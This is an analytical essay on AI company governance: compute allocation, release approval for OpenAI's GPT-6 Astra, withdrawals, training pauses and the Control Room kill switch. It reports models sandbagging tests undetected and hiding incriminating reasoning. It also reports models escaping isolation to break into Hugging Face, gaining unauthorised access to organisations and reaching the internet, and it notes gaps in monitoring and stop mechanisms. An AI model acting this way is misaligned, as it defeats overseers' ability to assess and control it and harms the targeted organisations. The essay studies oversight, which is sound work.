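The choices are hard even with this procedure. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that OpenAI's most intense internal conversations are about allocating compute, because people's productivity depends directly on how much they get. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* reports his complaint that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to launch new features and invest in research.

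Google once left much of the allocation of computing power to individual researchers. The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) describes the system at Google Brain, one of the company's two AI laboratories until 2023. Each researcher received credits to spend on chips, at a price that rose and fell with demand. Some pooled their credits, or used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. In effect, the person who knew most about an experiment decided whether it was worth the credits.

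That system suited many small experiments better than a few enormous training runs. In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, which had a more top-down structure. Individual researchers still have a pool of computing power, but Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, said it shrinks when the company is training a large model. In 2024 one such run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and some people abandoned their work. Dai said researchers who want more computing power now tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might improve the next version of Gemini, Google's main model.

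Most of these complaints come from people who left Google to found companies and have a reason to describe it as slow. One of them, Anna Goldie, said she no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on AlphaGo, has a stronger case. He left in 2024 after concluding that Google was giving too little compute to the later stages of training, and he expected reinforcement learning to be the next major source of progress. Companies have since made it central to training their best models. Central allocation can leave an idea like this underfunded when the people who believe in it do not control the budget.

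Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" that balances current customers against long-term research. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, has said that leaders make sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build leading models. In August 2026, analysts at SemiAnalysis doubted this, arguing that Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other companies, had won its long contest with Gemini for chips. This is an outside judgement, but Google was selling capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor, while Pichai was saying that computing power was short.

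The best-documented powers at Anthropic are over the people who run it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for selling shares to the public, describes an independent trust that generally elects a majority of the board and whose members have no financial stake. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Neither the trust nor the co-founders' company needs to approve individual training runs.

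Software makes many of the smaller decisions. Forlini describes a system that Anthropic built to match each job to one of several kinds of chip across its cloud suppliers. The company also tracks its revenue per dollar of compute, which was a little over two dollars in the second quarter, and wants to raise it. Moving a chip from an experiment to a paying customer raises this figure immediately, whereas the experiment may pay off a year later or never. Managers who relied too heavily on the figure would therefore give research too little compute.

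### Where the compute goes

So far, most spending on compute has gone to research and development. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for serving users. The estimate relies on figures shown to investors before the year ended, and on an assumption about how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years. It leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

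Only a small part of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The most expensive run was probably GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI estimates that it used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Mid-range values (63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12) give a cost of about $390 million, or 8% of the research total. The other final runs appear to have cost much less, so most of the compute went to experiments and to models that OpenAI did not release.

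An executive who approves every final run controls only a small share of the research compute directly. The rest depends on the budgets of many teams and the experiments they choose.

The figures for Anthropic do not separate experiments from final runs, but they do show the division between research and customers.

| Company and period | Research and development | Serving users | Research share |
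|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | About 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | About 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | About $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion | About 73% |

Epoch AI took the 2025 figures from press reports of Anthropic's projections near the end of the year. The 2026 row is a rougher estimate. It subtracts the $2.4 billion that Kahn gives as the cost of serving customers from the $8.945 billion total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The $2.4 billion may include items other than compute, and the remainder may include uses other than research, such as free accounts.

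Even so, serving customers does not seem to have crowded out Anthropic's research. Revenue grew about fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the cost of serving customers a little more than doubled. Anthropic earned much more from each chip it used to serve customers, which helped pay for the chips it kept for research.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI made an unusual public promise. Over four years, it would devote a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to the work of a new team called Superalignment. The team was set up to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when both men left.

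*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to that share. It had to compete for computing power in the ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. Between revisions, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity, but leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

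The promise was also vague. One source said that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. The base was fixed as well, since the promise covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that this came to 100 units, that the team was to get 5 units a year, and that OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and twice as much in each year after that. By the fourth year, the team's 5 units would be about 0.6% of the 800 in use. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

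OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. After Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", Altman and Brockman thanked him and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work about future ones. They did not give a figure for the team's compute.

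The sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it had worsened after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever took part, while one said it had been there from the start. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike supported it under his own name, so there is good evidence that OpenAI gave the team much less compute than the announcement suggested. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI strictly broke its promise, because less than one of the four years had passed and the company could in principle have spent the compute on alignment research outside the team.

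OpenAI promised its Superalignment team an amount of compute but did not give it the right to draw on it. The team had to ask each time, whereas a Google Brain researcher with credits could spend them without persuading a vice president. Sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for the team's share. If the team had controlled an account of chip-hours with a published total, the promise would have been much harder to neglect.

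### Moving compute away from automated AI research

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed a much larger reallocation. It was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. They feared that AI systems that do most of the work of improving AI could become more capable faster than people can test them, control them or prepare defences.

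The proposal would take effect only if such research crossed a risk threshold. Experts would first specify which activities are likely to pose severe risks and how much of each to allow. A company that crossed the threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff to other work. It could use them to serve more customers, develop applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, or make further automated research safer by improving the models or society's defences against misuse. The chips would stay in use, whereas they stand idle when a company halts a training run, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

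IFP does not think the current level of automation justifies a reallocation. It wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines now, with advice from companies and outside experts, so that a plan exists if progress suddenly accelerates. The guidelines would cover the thresholds, the amount of human oversight, the balance between capabilities and safety research, and ways to keep the companies commercially viable.

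If Anthropic had moved a third of its research compute to customers in the first half of 2026, the amount serving them would have nearly doubled. Customers might not have paid enough to use it all, which would have made the move a considerable risk for a company with huge fixed commitments to its suppliers.

Setting the threshold would be difficult too. Anthropic's tests suggest that progress sped up with its recent models, but IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no acceleration as of August 2026. A threshold based on measured acceleration might be reached too late, while one based on the amount of automation could restrict research that turns out to be harmless. IFP also leaves open who should direct the compute once a company crosses the threshold. It says that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate the shift in compute, yet asks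 whether the government should try to influence where it goes.

Companies would be reluctant to act alone, since a rival that kept its compute on automated research could overtake them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it will lose to competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A reallocation would require Anthropic to give up, at least temporarily, what it regards as the core of its business. Rules that applied only in the United States could also put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones.

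An agreement among companies or countries would therefore need a way to check compliance. Counting chips is not enough, because they look equally busy whether a model is answering a customer or designing an experiment for its own developer. IFP recommends that companies publish how they divide their compute and how much of it runs experiments that AI designed, but it does not want the law to require this. It also proposes a government and industry consortium to develop verification technology, including a data centre whose use outsiders could fully check. Until such verification is possible, a promise to move compute would have much the same weakness as OpenAI's promise of 20%, because outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept it.

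## Approving and withdrawing a release

After training a model, a company has to decide who may use it. This decision is harder to reverse than most earlier ones. A training team can return to a checkpoint, but a company can't undo what people did with a model while it was available. The leading American companies make the decision themselves, mostly under procedures they wrote.

OpenAI's procedure is the easiest to follow from start to finish, because the company has published its rules and much about one difficult case, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and it was the first model the company placed at its highest danger level for hacking.

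### OpenAI's rules

The main rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose April 2025 version covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches *High* if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and *Critical* if it could open a new route with no real precedent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

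The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 applies parts of these rules to Californian and European law. When OpenAI (2026) announced it, the company called the older document the foundation of its approach. The new framework refers readers to that document's appendix for details of who decides.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety framework on 18 August because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. It declared Astra Critical two weeks after announcing the rewrite and released the model two days later.

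Anyone who can change the rules while a model is awaiting approval has a lot of influence over whether it is approved. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and the company's leadership decides on both those changes and releases.

### Measuring what Astra could do

The procedure starts with automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance what score suggests that a model may have crossed a threshold. To find the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use its highest settings, the best available harness and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people often find better ways to use a model later. If the results leave doubt, the advisory group can ask for "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies by outsiders.

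A model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so they built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. On this version, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that escaped from a protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

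These results make the rating convincing, but people still had to interpret them. Twenty flaws in one program are a small sample, and the threshold does not define how many systems count as "many". OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation, which caused a delay of several weeks.

The tests also depend on the model performing as well as it can. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform in tests, could do so without the monitors noticing. It was also less likely than Sol to write incriminating thoughts in its visible reasoning. This mattered little for Astra's hacking rating, because its score was already high enough for the top one. It would matter much more for a model that scored just below a threshold, since the approvers would have to consider whether it had deliberately underperformed.

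### The argument that Astra was safe enough

The testers' results go into a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI also prepares a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. OpenAI treats a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk, as a long-term aim, and these two reports together are the closest it has to one.

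For Astra, the argument had to cover both the danger that criminals would use the model and the danger that the model would attack something on its own.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, as a defence against criminals. On a set of jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol 59%. This is a big improvement, but an attacker can try again. Real attempts are not independent, but if they were, and each had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or 59%. If a separate program also blocked nine in ten of the requests that got past the model (a figure invented for illustration), the chance of success would fall to 0.85% per attempt and about 8% over ten attempts. This is why OpenAI relied on several layers, including classifiers that check requests, stricter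 refusals for suspicious accounts, and investigations afterwards.

To address the second danger, OpenAI offered evidence from "honeypot" tests, which gave the model very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when its normal safeguards were off, while Astra never did. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests. A model that cheats 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 tests without cheating. OpenAI therefore also monitored Astra's actions and reasoning whenever it used tools, both inside the company and for customers, which took significant compute.

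OpenAI also planned to narrow the release by limiting the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI would later use a programme called Daybreak Blue to extend them to people who defend computer systems.

The framework's rules on decision-making don't specify who writes the two reports. The obvious candidate is the preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, but its status became unclear in 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The company also had a separate programme on safety cases. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a published letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions that Wang co-led this programme before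 OpenAI dismissed all three.

### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes, such as releasing the model on different terms. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group's task as advising leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

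The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. He also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles disagreements within the group. Leadership can decide without the group, since under the framework it has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

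In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the chief executive has formal authority over a release, and the advisory group probably has much of the real authority. He is unlikely to know as much about V8 exploits as the people who tested for them, so he will usually have good reason to follow their recommendation. But he may know a lot about the consequences of delay, and his right to overrule them matters when he does. He can't overrule them in secret, because OpenAI promises to record the group's reasoning, and employees may request a summary of its recommendation, except for highly sensitive parts.

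The group does make a few decisions on its own. It decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, since the uncertainty could otherwise be an easy way to avoid a review.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI's written justification for accepting the remaining risk must also cover the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A later reviewer can then check whether any of those conditions have occurred. But neither of OpenAI's two public summaries for Astra includes the advisory group's recommendation or names the person who approved the release.

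### The earlier decision to let staff use a model

OpenAI releases a model to its own staff before releasing it to the public. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises the rules OpenAI published in November for both releases. A model must pass a review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and the board's safety committee oversees them.

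During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment and does not assume that it will behave well. Once staff start using it, the model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before staff get access, testers look for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replay records of real programming work to see how the model would have behaved. For Astra, OpenAI made this evaluation "blocking", so a failure would have kept the model from staff.

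Before public release, a model undergoes further safety tests, automated attacks on its safeguards and, if it is among the most capable, tests by outsiders. Reviewers also go back over the warnings that monitoring produced while staff were using the model. An advantage of releasing in stages is that several weeks of ordinary work can reveal problems nobody thought to test for.

However, the reviews come too late for a model that can do harm while researchers are testing it. In July 2026, during a hacking evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI research model escaped its isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face. Nobody had approved the model for staff or public use. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on it because the company had underestimated its abilities. A rule that increases protection once a model is known to be dangerous can't help much when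 the model can do harm during the test that would reveal the danger. OpenAI has since strengthened its controls on research, including by pausing training after the incident.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide

Most leading AI companies now have a policy of this kind. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists accountability, including some form of internal and external oversight, among their shared features. The policies differ in who makes the final decision. In the table, the entries on Anthropic's internal procedure are based on its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, and the Google DeepMind row is based on its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

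| Company | Proposer | Adviser | Decider | Veto holder | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff who prepare the capabilities and safeguards reports | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The board | Outside tests of the most capable models, and four embedded assessors |
| Anthropic | Staff who prepare similar reports | Internal and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Either of the two deciders | Outside review of whether it followed its policy, and a pledge to embed evaluators |
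| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare a safety case | Safety specialists inside the company | A company governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council | No separate holder named | Outside testers, largely at Google's discretion |

Anthropic requires two people to approve a release, which protects against one person's haste or poor judgement. It protects less against an interest they share in releasing the model, since one of them, the Responsible Scaling Officer, was in 2025 Jared Kaplan, a founder of the company. Under the 2025 policy, the two must show their decision and the evidence to the board and the company's independent trust before release. The trust can elect different directors, but it has no direct right to block a model.

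In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with a third version, which introduced regular public reports on risk but weakened an earlier promise to hold models back unilaterally if safeguards were not ready. The company argued that a developer who stopped alone might leave the field to less careful ones. The change shows that voluntary rules are limited because a company can rewrite its own rules when they become burdensome.

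Google DeepMind's framework is the only one of the three built explicitly around a safety case. When a model reaches one of the framework's danger levels, it can go on general release only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate. That body is a committee inside the company, so outsiders have a harder time knowing whom to hold responsible than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Releases that tested the rules

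In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review such releases beforehand. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that the board had not approved the trial. Microsoft at first denied that the trial used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that it had mixed in results from an early version without the board's review. Some of OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of the trial from an employee, not from Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

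The trial came up again in 2026, when Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model was very dangerous, but said that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful." This seems right. A company can learn whether people follow its procedure only by watching what they do when it is inconvenient, and it is better to learn this with a harmless model.

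The joint board's formal right to approve the trial had little effect because the people running it could start without asking. A technical barrier would have worked better. If Microsoft had needed a key from the board to run the model, for example, it could not have forgotten or ignored the board.

Musk's lawyers also claimed that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, the governance expert David Schizer testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was commenting on claims that the lawyers still had to prove, so his testimony is not evidence that they were true. But his standard is right, because a good outcome does not show that the person who skipped the review had the authority to do so.

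Both disputes were partly about what counts as a release. Companies can give users access to a system while calling it a test, a preview or an experiment. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this problem by covering significant changes in how an existing model is used, such as letting customers retrain it or publishing its *weights*, the learned parameters, which would let anyone run it.

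In April 2026, Anthropic declined to offer Claude Mythos Preview to everyone because it judged that the model was a leap forward in hacking. It instead gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. In June, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

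The restricted release of Mythos Preview is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue for safety, at least for two months. Epoch AI later found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, though how much it helped people find them was less clear. Anthropic therefore had a sound reason for caution, but the restriction also advertised how powerful the model was. A restricted release avoids an all-or-nothing decision, but the company has to decide who deserves access, which here meant choosing which organisations could protect themselves first.

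### Withdrawing a model

Companies have much clearer rules for releasing models than for withdrawing them. The *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to check reasonable evidence that its safeguards are failing and to review whether those safeguards are still sufficient, but it sets no condition under which OpenAI must withdraw a model.

A model stays inside the company until someone approves its release, which corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Once released, it stays in use until someone objects. The company may therefore keep a model in use despite a doubt that would have been enough to delay its release.

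OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update on 25 April, began to reverse it three days later, and afterwards said it had been wrong to set the testers' impressions aside. It also decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block future releases, as other safety problems already could.

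Reversing that update was fairly easy because the previous version was still available and few people depended on the new one yet. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Many users were attached to the old model and protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI had the right to make both withdrawals, but its customers largely determined whether it could carry out the second. Businesses that have built products around a model have an even stronger reason to object.

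A company can also withdraw part of a model, by closing the accounts of people who misuse it or switching off a feature. 日本時事新聞 reports that after a release, OpenAI uses both AI agents and people to look for hackers, attempts to make biological weapons, and misbehaviour by the model itself. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which a safeguard that looks at one conversation can't do. None of this works once a company has published a model's weights, because anyone can keep a copy, so the company can't reverse that kind of release.

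### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they review risks and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively internally. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and any outside involvement in it.

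The law leaves the decision with the company. It does not set a maximum level of risk, and the state does not approve models. But it makes a company's own promises legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

The first public dispute about this came within weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputed. A company that can be fined for breaking its published rules has a reason to keep them, but also a reason to write them vaguely. Regulators will need to check how precise the rules are as well as whether companies keep them.

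The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. It explains how a developer can meet the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Companies that sign agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its serious risks acceptable. They must also send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time of release, and must usually bring in independent evaluators. They are expected to assign responsibility for these risks to particular people and bodies, and OpenAI gives the oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI also undertakes to consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, except when the models have not changed materially or it is about to release a better one.

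Under the code, the company still decides what risk is acceptable, but the AI Act lets the European Commission order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model after release. The Commission's enforcement powers, which began in August 2026, don't include a right to approve releases in advance.

The US federal government has relied more on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test important models before release. A federal order in 2026 provided for voluntary review before release. Companies also signed commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026. Voluntary review can give companies knowledge they lack, particularly about weapons, where much of the relevant information is classified. It does not give the government a veto, but a company that sells to the government or needs its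 goodwill might hesitate to ignore a warning.

### The objection that companies approve their own products

An AI company approves its own models for release, whereas a drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new medicine. Critics object that the people who decide stand to gain from a release and would bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster.

To take invented figures, suppose that releasing a model a month early would earn its developer $300 million and add a 1% chance of an accident costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the early release is a bad idea. But if the company could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $200 million, which leaves it with an expected gain of $100 million. An honest and well-informed chief executive could approve this release if he thought only about the company.

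OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. It would have to say so publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is sensible in a single case, because strict safeguards on one model achieve little when an equally capable one is freely available. But if companies do this routinely, the least careful one influences everyone else's standards.

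One reply to the objection is that a board can represent the public. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation oversees OpenAI's safety decisions through the Safety and Security Committee, which must consider only the nonprofit's mission in those decisions. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had formally requested a delay "two times" and had often asked for more information before a final review. The committee therefore has some power in practice. But the testimony does not show whether it ever opposed a release that leadership was determined to make, which would be a much harder test of its independence.

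Boards also depend on what the company tells them, as the trial in India showed. Outside testers can help if they see enough. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study the behaviour and inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that they would examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They are to work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under rules about conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

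Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that outside researchers would have "employee level" access, following a similar pledge by Anthropic, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and thinks the programme may well satisfy the White House commitments, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He hopes it is a step towards keeping that pledge.

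Four capable groups looking inside the company are a big improvement on testers who see only a finished model for a few days. But assessors can only advise against a release, not prevent it, and a company that controls their access may learn to show them what it does well. Publication gives them some power if it comes early enough. OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra two days before the release and published the full details on the day of release, so outsiders could check the reasoning afterwards but had almost no time to change the decision.

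Some defenders of the present system argue that a regulator would not do better. The knowledge needed to judge a new model is mostly inside the company, changes every few months and is hard to pass on. Jensen and Meckling's reasoning would therefore leave the decision with the company. But their theory also requires the decision-maker to use that authority for the right purpose, and the accident example shows why a company may not. A reasonable compromise would let companies decide on ordinary releases but require an outsider's approval for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had no models at that level before Astra. The outsider would need its own experts and access to the evidence from the start of testing, or its approval would be a formality.

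Any outside check also needs employees who are willing to talk. In their letter to the board's safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group, Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. This account comes from three people who had just lost their jobs, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. But one of them had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, so they knew how much an outside investigator relies on people inside. The new assessors' protocols provide for discussions with employees, which will be much less useful if employees think a frank answer could get them fired.

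## Pausing and stopping a system

OpenAI interrupted the training of its most capable models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. Resigning a game is final, but a team that halts a training run can keep a checkpoint and continue later, so the main drawbacks are delay and idle chips. Someone then has to decide when to resume and what evidence to require first.

### The August pause

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) attributed the first interruption to the July break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be Critical for hacking. The company published this account on 18 August, after stopping a good deal of work.

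Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release for two weeks. On 18 August, its largest planned run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to test the new safeguards.

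Each job had to meet new requirements for isolation and monitoring before it could resume. Before resuming the largest run, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs, but it did not announce a threshold for that evidence.

OpenAI didn't say in the announcement who made the decision, though it was probably the company's leadership, which also decides on releases. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI never said when the slowdown had started or would end.

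OpenAI had already committed in writing to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security standards fit for that level, as quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical, but it let some of Astra's training continue in jobs that met the new standards. This seems consistent with the commitment's wording, but the wording is easy to satisfy because a company can specify a standard quickly. OpenAI also wrote the new standards itself and judged whether its own jobs met them.

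Anthropic decided not to pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's safeguards may have been good enough, but no outsider had the right to compare the two companies' evidence and overrule either of them.

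### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it stopped the affected run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

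OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but the wider halt seems to have begun several days after the first run stopped. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, OpenAI decided on the wider halt a few hours after a disclosure on 25 September about how its agents had behaved on government websites.

| | August | September |
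|---|---|---|
| Reason | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | A model in training reached the internet |
| Stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for two weeks, and the largest planned run for longer | The affected run, then all training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Apparently customers' use, and work on less capable models |
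| Decision-maker | Not named | Not named |
| Needed before resuming | Better isolation and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further simulated attacks on the system |

The September conditions were clearer, probably because OpenAI had written down its assumptions in a safety case. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the model did reach the internet, the company could see at once which assumption had failed and what it had to fix. In August, it had to develop new standards during the pause.

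OpenAI still judged for itself whether it had met the conditions. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI said on 23 October that it had resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models and had barred internet access during frontier training. By OpenAI's dates, the pause had ended three weeks before that statement.

### Halting a job within 35 seconds

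The September incident also raised doubts about whether OpenAI could stop a model quickly. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch failed. In November, OpenAI described Control Room, a central system for tracking jobs that use a model on the company's research computers, including training, evaluation and data processing.

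凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how OpenAI's Control Room works. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training. When a monitor finds a problem, it can raise an alert or, if the risk is high enough, pause the job by sending the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The pause can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software caches permissions and may briefly use an outdated one. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

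As described, Control Room cuts off the model's output, but it would not by itself stop a program the model had already started on another computer.

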